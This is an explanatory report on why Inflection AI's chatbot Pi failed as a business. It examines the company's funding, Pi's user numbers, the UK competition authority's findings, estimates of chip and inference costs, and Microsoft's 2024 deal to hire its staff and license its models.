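# Inflection AI's chatbot Pi: users, costs and revenue

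## What Pi was, who funded it and how it was meant to earn money

Inflection AI is an AI company in Palo Alto, California. In May 2023 it launched Pi, a free chatbot for friendly and supportive conversation. The company raised roughly $1.5 billion within about fifteen months of its founding. In March 2024 it claimed that Pi had a million daily users, and twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection AI's chief executive, its chief scientist and almost all of their staff. The remaining company switched to selling AI to businesses, but later returned to consumer products with Pi Journeys, which is for people going through changes such as parenthood or a new career.

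Pi never became a business, and there are three plausible reasons. It may have had too few users. The models behind it may have cost more than any free chatbot could bring in. Or Inflection may have had a sound idea but pursued it at the wrong scale or cost. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what Inflection built, who funded it and how it expected to make money.

### The company and its founders

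Mustafa Suleyman announced Inflection in March 2022 on the website of Greylock, the venture capital firm that incubated it, and called it an "AI-first consumer products company". Suleyman, who became chief executive, had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and had later worked on AI products and policy at Google. Karén Simonyan, who had led a research team at DeepMind, became chief scientist. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, had co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. He remained a full-time partner at Greylock and gave Inflection about one day a week, according to Konrad in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*.

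The founders set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gives that purpose as using AI to improve human well-being and productivity. The form does not exempt a company from earning money, and Inflection's stockholders had invested a great deal.

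### What Pi did

Pi stands for "personal intelligence". At its launch on 2 May 2023, it worked only in English. People could use it through a website, an iPhone app, text messages, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. For logged-in users, it kept track of a hundred turns of conversation across all these channels. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, kept nothing from earlier sessions.

Pi differed from ChatGPT most in how it replied. ChatGPT usually answered a question, often at length and with several options, while Pi was likely to offer a sympathetic sentence and ask a question back. Konrad watched a demonstration in which Pi was asked how to tell a boss about plans to quit. Pi offered support, then asked why the user wanted to leave and whether they were sure. When pressed on how much notice to give, it suggested checking the contract and the company's policies. Suleyman thought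 ten or twenty such exchanges would bring out what a person really wanted to know or talk through. Konrad thought this might help people who needed to vent, but also found Pi "relentlessly bland".

Inflection had chosen these limits. Suleyman told Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, that Pi would not write code, school essays, long lists or marketing strategies, and that he hoped this narrower range would make it somewhat safer. Short replies served the same purpose by giving the model less room to drift into something hostile or strange. Inflection called the resulting warm, attentive manner "EQ", for emotional intelligence, and promoted it as Pi's advantage over its rivals.

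Conversation was supposed to be only the first stage. Suleyman wanted Pi to become a "chief of staff" that would schedule, prioritise and carry out tasks for its owner. After the Microsoft deal, Fortune (2024) noted that this original vision looked very different from the empathetic chatbot Inflection brought to market. By March 2024 Pi could also help with code and mathematics and search the web, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the post that introduced its newest model. These additions made Pi more useful but also more like ChatGPT. A customer asked to pay for Pi at that point would have been comparing two general assistants, of which Pi was the kinder, whereas in 2023 they would have been paying mostly for company.

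### The investors, two of whom were also suppliers

Inflection raised $1.525 billion in two rounds. The first, in early 2022, brought in $225 million from Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the former Meta technology chief Mike Schroepfer, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the musician Will.i.am, and the investment firms Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer. Inflection AI (2023) announced the second round, of $1.3 billion, on 29 June 2023, eight weeks after Pi's launch. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and a new investor, the chipmaker Nvidia, led it. The round valued the company at $4 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024).

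Microsoft and Nvidia were also Inflection's suppliers. Pi ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft's *Inflection AI takes slice of chatbot revolution, accelerates development time with Pi* (2023) showcased the company as a customer. Nvidia made the chips for the very large computing cluster that Inflection was assembling with the cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft was also a lender to Inflection and a competitor, since it had its own chatbot and a multibillion-dollar stake in OpenAI.

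Because of these overlapping roles, the size of the $1.3 billion round is weak evidence that its backers had seen how Pi would pay for itself. Suleyman called it "a very traditional round" and said that Inflection remained free to work with whomever it liked. That may well be right, but a company that sells chips or computing gains from a big new customer even if that customer never turns a profit. Reuters reported that the round was a mix of cash and cloud credit, according to DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023). Cloud credit buys only computing time, so an unknown part of the sum could not be spent on salaries.

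### Training, inference and active users

Pi ran on Inflection's own foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then builds products on. Two kinds of computing cost matter for a chatbot. The first is the cost of training the model, most of which is for computing time on specialised chips. The developer pays it before anyone uses the model, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people eventually do. Training cost is highest for frontier models, those at or near the best performance of their time, and the developer has to pay it again whenever it wants a better model.

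Inference cost is what it takes to run the finished model each time a user sends a message. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed the Microsoft deal, explains in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that larger models need more computing for every reply, and counts computing among a developer's most significant costs. Inference cost grows with use, whereas one more visitor to most free websites costs the owner almost nothing. Pi's short replies helped keep this cost down, but Pi was also designed to keep a conversation going where another chatbot would have answered once and stopped, which added to the cost.

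In March 2024 Inflection claimed one million daily and six million monthly active users, without defining "active". These measures usually count the different people who use a product at least once in a day or in a month. Someone who opens an app every day adds one to both figures, but thirty people who each open it on a different day of a thirty-day month add thirty to the monthly figure and only one to each day's figure. The monthly figure is therefore larger, and the gap between the two gives a rough idea of how habitual the use is.

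### The plan to charge users

Pi was free to use without limit, but Suleyman wanted its users to pay. He told Kahn at the launch that Inflection would probably offer Pi or a successor by subscription, because a company paid by its customers shares their interests, while one that sells their data or attention does not. He drew the same contrast with Google in his interview with Konrad. If Inflection held to this, it could not use advertising, the usual way to fund a free consumer service. When Konrad asked how and when the company would charge, it declined to comment.

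Ten months later the plan had hardly changed. Pi was still free, and revenue was to come from users, beginning with a paid subscription, but Suleyman said in Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* that the company had yet to settle the price. In the longer run he hoped to charge users for progress, such as reaching a goal they had set within Pi. Axios compared this to Sierra, a start-up that charges businesses for each customer service conversation its AI handles without human help. Counting those conversations is much easier than establishing that a person has become less lonely or better organised, or that Pi was the cause. Inflection would also have to rely on confirmation from the same user it would then charge.

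A little arithmetic shows what a subscription had to achieve. Suppose a chatbot has *U* monthly active users, that a fraction *s* of them (the paying share) subscribes at *p* dollars a month, and that inference for the average user costs *c* dollars a month. What is left each month after inference is

*U* × (*s* × *p* − *c*)

and from this the company must pay for training, staff and everything else. The three explanations of Pi's failure fit into this expression. Too few users means that *U* was too small. If frontier models are beyond the means of any free chatbot, then either *c* exceeds *s* × *p*, so that every additional user deepens the loss, or the training bill is larger than the whole sum can plausibly become. On the third explanation the bracket can be positive and the sum large enough, for a company whose spending suits its audience. For Pi itself *p* did not exist and *s* was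 zero. Growth added to Inflection's costs and brought in no subscription revenue at all.

### The plan to sell to businesses

Inflection had a second possible source of income. *Inflection AI Rolls Out In-House LLM Behind Generative AI Chatbot Pi* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the company began to offer Inflection-1, the model behind Pi, through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its replies. In practice, developers and businesses could join a waiting list. On the sign-up form, *Join the waitlist*, Inflection AI asked them what they wanted to do with a "Conversational API" and promised that they would be among the first to get it.

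The company also called itself an "AI studio", but the meaning of the phrase changed. In the June 2023 funding announcement, it meant a firm that creates personal AIs. In the CMA's account of early 2024, the "AI studio business" was a planned service that would adapt Inflection's models to the needs of each business customer, including giving them a Pi-like manner if the customer wanted one.

The API announcement shows that Inflection's plan to sell to businesses existed by mid-2023, but it had not become a second business by the time of the deal. *The new Inflection* (2024), Inflection AI's statement on the day that it changed course, said that the company had "long planned" to open its technology to developers and enterprises. Microsoft went further, telling the CMA that business sales were an essential source of money for the consumer side. Both had reason to stress continuity, because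 Inflection was explaining a sudden change and Microsoft was arguing that the real business had stayed behind at Inflection. However, very few of the internal documents that the CMA obtained discussed an offering for businesses, and those that did treated it as secondary to personal AI and a support for it. Most of the staff worked on personal AI. The potential customers that the CMA contacted could name nothing that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of established suppliers.

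### What Inflection earned

No reliable figure for Inflection's revenue before the deal appears to be public. Microsoft told the CMA that it believed Inflection "had not yet monetised its products", so it gave no estimate of Inflection's market share. Microsoft was well placed to know as an investor and lender, but its belief is weaker evidence than a set of accounts. Inflection gave the CMA a figure for its 2023 UK revenue, but it is redacted in the published decision. The CMA adds only that the deal did not meet the turnover test for a merger review, which could be true whether Inflection's revenue was zero or substantial.

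Suleyman gave the most direct account in an interview with Bloomberg about the move to Microsoft, saying, as Bass paraphrased him, that Inflection had not found an effective business model. That is consistent with some small income from early business customers, but not with a working subscription, which Inflection never had. The company depended on investors' money. Suleyman told Axios in March 2024 that Inflection, then about 70 people, was basically always fundraising, and Bass reported that it had talked to several investors about new money in the months before the deal.

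### Timeline to 19 March 2024

- **March 2022:** Suleyman and Hoffman announce Inflection, with Simonyan as the third founder.
- **Early 2022:** Inflection raises $225 million.
- **2 May 2023:** Pi launches, free of charge.
- **June 2023:** Inflection offers businesses an API to its model and, on 29 June, announces $1.3 billion in new funding.
- **November 2023:** Inflection announces Inflection-2, its next major foundation model.
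- **7 March 2024:** Inflection presents Inflection-2.5 and publishes user figures for the first time. Pi's subscription still has no price.
- **19 March 2024:** Microsoft announces that it has hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff. Inflection says that it will now build AI for business customers.

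## The case that Pi had too few users

The simplest explanation is that Pi never attracted enough users. The CMA took roughly this view in September 2024. It found that Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot websites, that Inflection had been unable to "materially increase or sustain" its user numbers, and that rivals could easily copy many of the features it was developing if consumers came to value them. Microsoft had made a similar argument to the CMA, saying that Pi was far behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and also behind Anthropic's Claude, Character.AI (where people talk to invented characters) and Poe (which offers many companies' chatbots in one place). Microsoft added that, with so few users, subscriptions were unlikely to raise enough to fund Inflection's models.

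Microsoft stood to gain from this argument, because a merger authority is more likely to clear a deal when the target is small. Inflection had a reason to make Pi look popular when it published its user figures, since it was still looking for money.

### What Inflection reported

Inflection AI published these figures on 7 March 2024, except for the growth rate, which Suleyman gave to Axios:

- one million daily and six million monthly active users
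- more than four billion messages exchanged with Pi since its launch
- an average conversation of 33 minutes, with one in ten lasting over an hour
- about 60% of the people who talked to Pi in any given week returning the next week
- growth in the user base of around 10% a week for the previous two months.

The company also claimed "higher monthly stickiness than leading competitors", but it did not name the competitors or give a number.

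Pi's one million daily users were about 17% of its six million monthly users. At that rate, each monthly user talked to Pi on an average of five days in a thirty-day month. A minority may have used it much more often. If half a million people talked to Pi every day, the other 5.5 million came on fewer than three days each, on average. The long conversations suggest that Pi did have some devoted users, who would also have been the most likely to pay.

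Growth of 10% a week compounds quickly. Over eight weeks it multiplies the user base by 1.1⁸, or 2.14, so Pi's audience would have slightly more than doubled since early January. Taken together with the return rate, however, it also means that Pi was losing people quickly. Of every 100 people who used Pi in one week, about 60 came back the next. To grow by 10%, Pi needed 110 users in that second week, so the other 50 had to be newcomers or people returning after a break. Nearly half of each week's users, in other words, had not talked to Pi the week before. (This assumes that the growth rate applied to weekly users, which Suleyman did not specify.)

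Message counts allow a rough check on Suleyman's growth figure. Turing Post (2023), in *Inflection AI*, reproduced a company announcement of 5 September 2023 that Pi had passed one billion messages, or about 8 million a day over its first four months. The next three billion took six months, at about 16 million a day. The daily rate therefore doubled between the midpoints of the two periods, which are 22 weeks apart, so it grew by only about 3% a week. Either growth sped up sharply at the start of 2024 or Suleyman's figure was too high.

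Om.co's *Microsoft's brazen AI inflection* (2024), published three days after the deal, put Pi at barely two million monthly users, a third of what Inflection claimed. The lower number may have been older. If Pi was growing 10% a week and had six million users in early March, it would have had about 2.8 million two months earlier.

### How far Pi was behind ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in November 2023 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Inflection published no weekly figure for Pi, but it must have been between the daily figure of one million and the monthly figure of six million, because counts over longer periods include more occasional users. ChatGPT's weekly audience was therefore between about 17 and 100 times as large as Pi's.

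Monthly figures narrow the range, though they rest on outside estimates. *How are consumers using generative AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put ChatGPT at 200 million monthly users in June 2023, about 33 times Pi's total nine months later. *Similarweb takes a look at web traffic to AI chat platforms* (Price, 2024), which summarises estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reports that the website of Google's chatbot had 51.7 million unique visitors in February 2024. That is nearly nine times the number of people Inflection claimed for Pi across every channel.

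Barr (2024), in *Inflection's implosion and ChatGPT's stall reveal AI's consumer problem*, called a million daily users "a disaster" for an online consumer company supposedly worth $4 billion, noting that X had more than 200 million and Instagram more than 500 million. The comparison is harsh, because both are long-established social networks that rely on advertising, which earns little from each person and so needs enormous audiences, whereas Pi was less than a year old and Inflection meant to charge for it. Barr's complaint about the valuation is harder to answer. Investors had valued Inflection at about $4,000 for each daily user Pi would have in March 2024, which made sense only if they expected many more.

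### What the CMA found

The CMA's main evidence on Pi's size was a set of Similarweb estimates of UK visits to 14 chatbot websites. In February 2024, the last full month before the deal, Pi ranked tenth and was "substantially smaller" than the ninth. The published decision puts ChatGPT's share of visits at 60–70%, Gemini's at 10–20%, Character.AI's at 5–10% and Pi's at 0–5%.

Pi's visits rose between January and April, but the CMA considered the increase insignificant, and Pi's share was broadly stable. Many of its rivals grew materially over the same months, some because of new products. Claude was the fastest-growing chatbot after Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web growth stagnates as Anthropic's Claude gains ground in AI race*. Inflection also released a new model that month, but Pi did not see comparable growth.

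The last six weeks of this period are poor evidence about Pi's prospects as an independent product. On 19 March, Microsoft hired away almost everyone who worked on Pi. Barr notes that Bloomberg first reported that Inflection was giving up the chatbot, then corrected the report to say Inflection would keep it running for now. Fast growth in April would have been surprising. Comparing January with February is fairer. At 10% a week, Pi's audience should have grown by almost half in a month, but the published bands for web visits are too wide to show whether visits grew that much.

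Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) also reports that Pi had too few users in Germany for the national competition authority to review the deal, even though it was worth more than €400 million. LexBlog says the authority accepts monthly active users as a substitute for turnover when it judges a digital company's presence in Germany. The German finding does not depend on website visits, but Pi had launched only in English, so a small German audience is weak evidence about how popular it was elsewhere.

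### Whether both accounts can be true

Much of the gap between Inflection's figures and the CMA's could come from what each counted. Similarweb's numbers covered website visits but not phone apps. By September 2023 people could talk to Pi on nine platforms, including WhatsApp and text messages, and only one was its website. Pi later added an Android app, according to AIPressRoom's *ChatGPT rival Pi launches on Android*, and it had a desktop app by March 2024. Popularity on the web was also a poor guide to popularity on phones. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2024) listed the 50 most-used AI products of January 2024 on the web and the 50 most-used on phones, and only five products appeared in both lists. Pi was not one of the five, so it was missing from at least one list.

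The comparison also covers only the UK, though that was probably one of Pi's stronger markets because it is English-speaking. Microsoft chose the 14 chatbots itself, on what it called an ad hoc, best-efforts basis. That choice could have distorted the comparison of growth rates, but it cannot have made Pi's rank look worse than it was, because adding more chatbots could not have moved Pi up.

So Pi could have had six million monthly users worldwide and still ranked tenth by UK web visits. The growth figures are harder to reconcile. The CMA also obtained monthly user numbers, for the UK and for the world, from Microsoft, Inflection and several other companies. It lacked data from too many important companies to calculate market shares, and it blacked out what the numbers showed in the published decision. But it used them in concluding that Inflection "has not been growing over the period relative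 to other competitors", and it wrote elsewhere that Pi had only limited growth in user numbers in 2024. Limited growth is inconsistent with an audience that doubles in eight weeks, and the difference between websites and apps cannot explain the disagreement, because monthly user numbers need not leave out apps.

The CMA's numbers may have run well into the spring, so that a weak April hid a strong January and February, or Suleyman may have been describing a short surge or only daily users. It is impossible to tell without the figures, but the CMA's account deserves more weight on this point. The CMA had the company's own data and no stake in the answer, while Suleyman was talking to a reporter when Inflection was "always fundraising". The totals of one and six million are more reliable, since nothing in the CMA's decision contradicts them.

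Microsoft stood to benefit if Pi looked small, but that does little to weaken the case that Pi had too few users. Microsoft supplied the Similarweb data, but it also told the CMA that the data were too unreliable to use, and the CMA rejected its main legal argument, that hiring the staff was not a merger. Microsoft's internal documents also support the CMA's view. In them, Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of other competitors but seldom mentioned Inflection, and it probably could not have arranged this to influence the CMA.

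### Whether EQ set Pi apart

A small product can grow if it offers something people want and can't get elsewhere, and Pi was supposed to offer EQ. The CMA asked competing developers how much EQ mattered and how good Inflection was at it, and their views on its importance varied widely. One company considered EQ very important for chatbots because it lets them respond properly to a user's emotional cues. Several were not concentrating on it or regarded it as one quality among many, alongside accuracy, price, speed and safety. Some expected EQ to matter more as chatbots became more capable. Another expected this only for special uses such as online therapy, and thought EQ would remain a marginal advantage at best for ordinary chatbots.

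Almost none of the companies would judge Pi itself. Nobody has an objective test of EQ, and some of the companies had never evaluated Pi or barely knew of it. One that rated EQ as particularly important was unfamiliar with Inflection's version. These answers are therefore weak evidence that Pi's EQ was poor, but much better evidence that Pi had not worried its competitors, since most of them would presumably have studied a product that was taking their users.

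Numerous competitors also said that Pi was not unique. One listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI as having good EQ in different respects, and another added Mistral's and Meta's chatbots. The way Inflection made Pi suggests that these competitors could have matched it. *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot* (Rivlin, 2025) describes how a "personality team" of engineers, two linguists and a former advertising creative director first listed traits for Pi to have, such as kindness, and traits for it to avoid, such as arrogance. People then scored the model's replies, an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the team repeated the process. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that other developers were already using to make their models polite and safe. Inflection's team may have had unusually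 good judgement about what to reward, but its members could take that judgement to another employer. Two competitors told the CMA that Inflection's engineers and managers were among its main strengths. Microsoft said that it had no interest in Pi's users.

The CMA's reasoning about copying implied that EQ was unlikely to win Pi many users. People who cared little about EQ would not come to Pi for it, and if many people did care, larger companies would add it to chatbots they already used. Inflection's best reply would have been that copying takes time and that users who confided in Pi would not want to start again with another chatbot. But four in ten of each week's users did not return the next week, which suggests that many had not become attached to Pi.

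Character.AI held people's attention much better than Pi did. According to Moore, the average user of its phone app opened it 298 times a month, or about ten times a day. Pi's average of five days a month looks low by comparison, though app sessions and days of use are different measures. People did seem to want company from a chatbot, and many found it at Character.AI.

### The advantage of owning the search engine or the phone

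Larger companies could also put a chatbot in front of people who were not looking for one. Microsoft told the CMA that Google was particularly well placed to win consumers because of its position in search and on mobile phones. In August 2024 Google announced a Gemini assistant for Android phones and iPhones, and the CMA cited this as a sign that competitors were already bringing to market the kind of assistant Inflection had only planned. Inflection had no search engine or phone operating system. It reached many people through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which all belong to Meta, which has a rival assistant.

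But owning such channels was neither necessary nor sufficient for attracting a large audience. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience, though OpenAI owned no search engine, phone or social network. Microsoft built Copilot into Bing and its office software, yet in early 2024 Copilot had no more than 5% of UK visits to the 14 chatbot websites, the same published band as Pi. Anthropic had no comparable way to reach consumers, but a year later Claude's website had 3.3 million visits a day worldwide and Copilot's had 2.4 million, according to Similarweb figures in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot that's gaining users*. These counts understate Copilot's reach because they exclude people who use it inside other Microsoft products. Even so, Pi's lack of such channels can explain why growth was hard, but not why Claude managed to grow when Pi did not.

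### Too few for what?

The CMA was deciding whether the loss of Pi would harm competition, and a company can be profitable without being a significant competitor to Microsoft or OpenAI. Claude was also small, with about 20 million web visits in February 2024 against ChatGPT's 1.6 billion, but Anthropic had an established business selling its models to companies. Inflection did not, so revenue from Pi's users would have had to cover nearly all of its costs.

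Inflection's founders seem to have had doubts well before the CMA did. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) reports that Hoffman and Suleyman met in the fall of 2023 to discuss the company's uncertain future, after Pi had attracted millions of monthly users. Six million users would be excellent for many subscription services with 70 employees. But Inflection was also trying to keep pace with OpenAI and Google in building frontier models, and having a smaller audience did not make that any cheaper.

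## The case that a free chatbot could not pay for frontier models

Six million monthly users might have supported a company with cheaper models. Microsoft's statement to the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to fund Inflection's models reflected the cost of those models as well as Pi's small audience. Others doubted that even a popular chatbot would make money. In July 2023, two months after Pi's launch, the technology investor Garry Tan wrote that he was "short chat interface", meaning that he would bet against it, and that he preferred business software that uses language models. Barr, who covered the Microsoft deal for Business Insider, thought events were proving Tan right, because either chatbots were not reaching the scale that a consumer internet business needs or nobody had found a clear way to earn much from them. Barr noted that OpenAI had by far the most popular chatbot but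 made a lot of its money by selling other developers access to its models.

Tan and Barr mainly doubted the revenue. Microsoft's argument also depends on costs, and a rough calculation can test it.

### The rising cost of training

Inflection compared its models with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Inflection reported that training Inflection-1 took about 4% as much computing as training GPT-4, and that the model reached about 72% of GPT-4's average performance on a range of tests. It reported that Inflection-2.5 took 40% as much computing and reached more than 94%. Inflection therefore used about ten times as much computing to gain about 22 percentage points.

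Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, had not known that GPT-4's training compute was public. Inflection may have used an estimate. But an error in that estimate would change both percentages by the same factor, so the tenfold increase from one model to the other would stay the same.

Suleyman planned to train much larger models. In June 2023 he said that Inflection's new computing cluster would let it train models "at least an order of magnitude larger" than GPT-4 (Shin and Kahn, 2023, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*). If he meant training compute, such a model would have needed at least 25 times as much as Inflection-2.5.

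### The 22,000-chip cluster

The cluster was to have about 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Inflection planned to use it both to train and to run models, according to insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023).

There seems to be no public confirmation that Inflection's cluster ever reached 22,000 chips. Two days before the funding announcement, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) put it at over 3,500 chips and promised a dramatic expansion within months. Nvidia gave the exact number, 3,584. The CMA mentions an "initial cluster" that Inflection had commissioned, but the published decision redacts the rest of the sentence.

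Inflection probably rented the chips. Nvidia described the 3,584-chip cluster as one that Inflection had helped to develop and CoreWeave operated. Longport (2023) also lists Inflection as obtaining its chips through the cloud providers Azure and CoreWeave. Shilov (2023) reported in *Cloud Provider Gets $2.3 Billion Debt Using NVIDIA's H100 as Collateral* that CoreWeave borrowed the money in August 2023 against its H100 hardware. This suggests CoreWeave owned the chips it rented out, though Shilov does not say which customers used them.

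Inflection may not have been able to stop paying for its rented computing capacity when it liked. After the Microsoft deal, it was looking for ways to shed surplus capacity, according to Coinspeaker's *Microsoft to Pay $650M to Inflection AI to License Its Software*, which cites a South China Morning Post report. This suggests that Inflection had signed long contracts, since without a long-term commitment it would have had no surplus to shed. If so, it owed much of the bill whether or not anyone used Pi.

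Inflection's investors may also have encouraged it to make ambitious plans. Malik (2024), a technology writer and investor, compared AI investments by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft to the "vendor financing" of the 1990s internet boom, when makers of network equipment funded the customers who bought it.

### How many subscribers the chips required

Suppose that Inflection had the whole cluster and paid $2 an hour for each chip, day and night. Suppose also that 5% of Pi's monthly users subscribed at $20 a month. All of these are assumptions, since Inflection published neither its chip costs nor a subscription price. The yearly sums are then

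22,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = $385 million in costs

6 million users × 5% × $20 × 12 months = $72 million in revenue

The chips alone would have cost more than five times what subscribers paid. To cover that cost, Pi would have needed 1.6 million subscribers, more people than used it on an average day. If 5% of monthly users paid, Pi would have needed 32 million monthly users. It had six million, so more than a quarter of them would have had to subscribe.

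Two dollars an hour was also close to the best price on the market. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that the best deals were around $2 and some desperate buyers paid more than $3. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, the price seemed to stay above $4.70 for most of 2023 unless the customer made a huge payment in advance, then fell to about $2.85 at the start of 2024. CoreWeave listed one version of the H100 at $4.25, according to Sacra's *Lambda's H100 Price Advantage*. Inflection probably got a discount as a very large customer, but it was buying during a shortage.

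| Price per chip-hour | Yearly cost of 22,000 chips | Subscribers needed at $20 a month | Monthly users needed at a 5% paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (best deals) | $385 million | 1.6 million | 32 million |
| $2.85 (start of 2024) | $549 million | 2.3 million | 46 million |
| $4.70 (most of 2023) | $906 million | 3.8 million | 75 million |

SemiAnalysis estimated that a relatively poor data centre operator, borrowing at 13% interest, could provide an H100 for about $1.53 an hour, including the cost of the server. Even if Inflection had paid only that, it would have needed about 24 million monthly users, four times as many as it claimed.

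The number of chips affects the total cost more than the hourly price does. The 3,584 chips of June 2023 would have cost $63 million a year at $2 per chip per hour, or $90 million at $2.85. Subscriptions worth $72 million would have covered the lower figure and most of the higher one, but left little or nothing for salaries.

Training Inflection-2.5 may not have been ruinously expensive either. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, Inflection-2.5 took 8 × 10²⁴. The announced capacity of the full cluster implies that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the final training run needed about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $11 million at $2 per chip-hour and $26 million at $4.70. Failed runs and experiments would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but the total could still be far less than a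 year's rent on 22,000 chips.

Microsoft's argument therefore holds for the cluster that Inflection planned, but it is much weaker for the models that Inflection had already made. A paid version of Pi might have covered the cost of computing for Inflection-2.5, but it would have needed several times as many users to pay for models ten times the size of GPT-4.

### What it cost to serve free users

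A common explanation for free chatbots' losses is that every message costs money and most users pay nothing. Pi's message counts allow a rough estimate of that cost. Pi handled an average of about 16 million messages a day in the six months to March 2024, and probably more by the end. The estimate here assumes 24 million a day, or about 8.8 billion a year.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To reply, a model must read the earlier conversation as well as write a few new sentences. If this takes 1,000 tokens per message and a million tokens cost between $1 and $10, inference would have cost between $9 million and $88 million a year.

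Even the upper figure is less than a quarter of the lowest yearly bill for the full cluster. Adding the two would count some costs twice, because Inflection meant to run Pi on some of the same chips. Serving free users would have cost $385 million only if messages averaged about 4,400 tokens at the highest price, $10. Some users with long histories may have reached that number, since Pi kept track of a hundred turns, but it is less likely as an average. The $10 price is also high for a company running its own model, which pays no seller's profit.

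Inference costs come to between 12 cents and $1.22 a month for each of Pi's six million monthly users. If 5% of users had paid $20 a month for a subscription, revenue would have averaged $1 per user. Across most of the cost range, adding users would therefore have improved Inflection's finances. At the top of the range, it would have increased the company's losses.

Free users were therefore probably not the main burden. Inflection limited free use of Pi in August 2024 to reduce the load on its chips, but by then it was building up its service for businesses, so the limit is weak evidence about Pi's costs before the deal.

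### Whether cheaper models could have closed the gap

Inflection's answer to the argument about cost was that its models were unusually efficient. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection-2.5 performed about as well as many competitors on standard tests but cost less to train and run than some of the leading models. This account is more believable because it did not support Microsoft's claim that Inflection was a weak competitor.

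But the savings were too small to make the plan work. If Inflection could have done everything it wanted with 40% of the planned chips, the ratio it claimed for training, it would have needed 8,800 chips, costing $220 million a year at the early-2024 price of $2.85 per chip per hour. Covering that would still have taken 18 million monthly users, three times as many as Pi had.

Efficiency also did not give Inflection a lasting lead. When Inflection-2.5 came out, Willison put it in the same class as GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large. A month earlier, he had put only GPT-4 in that class. A competitor later told the CMA that models released after Inflection-2.5 had matched or surpassed Inflection's. Inflection had reached GPT-4's level cheaply, but several other companies reached it at about the same time, and Inflection would have had to spend again to keep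 up. It could have avoided that expense by letting Pi fall behind, but it was selling Pi as a rival to the best models.

### The founders' decision

Rivlin writes in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that by early 2024, Inflection's founders had realised they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months alone. After that, they might need $4 billion or $6 billion more. The founders made these estimates knowing how efficient their models were.

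Two billion dollars was more than Inflection had raised in total. Under the same assumptions about price and paying share, earning that much from subscriptions would have required 8.3 million subscribers and therefore 167 million monthly users, close to the 200 million that Andreessen Horowitz estimated for ChatGPT in mid-2023. Rivlin points out that Microsoft, Google and Meta could pay such bills from cash reserves of tens of billions of dollars each, while Inflection had to keep looking for investors.

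Rivlin also quotes a founder who had given up on his start-up and predicted that no consumer AI start-up would succeed in the next five to ten years. He had an obvious reason to believe that nobody else could have succeeded either. The $2 billion estimate is better evidence because it was the basis for a decision, but it covers the cost of the founders' ambitions rather than the cost of keeping Pi running.

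A source the CMA does not name told it that Inflection had considered a business-to-business model before deciding on the Microsoft deal. The CMA also heard that the deal gave the team the money it needed to keep working on consumer AI. The people who had built Pi still wanted to make consumer products, but they now wanted a much larger company to pay for them.

*Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had been talking to Suleyman for months before the announcement. The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, six days before Inflection published Pi's user figures and Suleyman told Axios that a subscription was still to come. A letter of intent does not always lead to a deal, so Inflection may still have been considering a subscription, but by then it was at best one of two plans.

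### What Microsoft paid and who received it

Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, as The Information first reported. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* divides this into $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and roughly $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to take legal action over the hiring of its staff. The CMA describes both agreements but withholds the amounts. It also says Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the company could spend it.

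Malik thought the fee was unusually large for a model that few developers used, and called it a way to get the benefits of an acquisition without making one. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. On either account, Microsoft was paying largely for the team, so the price is weak evidence of what Pi was worth as a business.

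Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reported that Greylock, Dragoneer and some others would receive 1.5 times what they had invested. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reported that this was the return for the first round, and that investors in the $1.3 billion round would receive 1.1 times their money. Both groups also kept their shares. Hoffman called this "a good outcome" for all of them.

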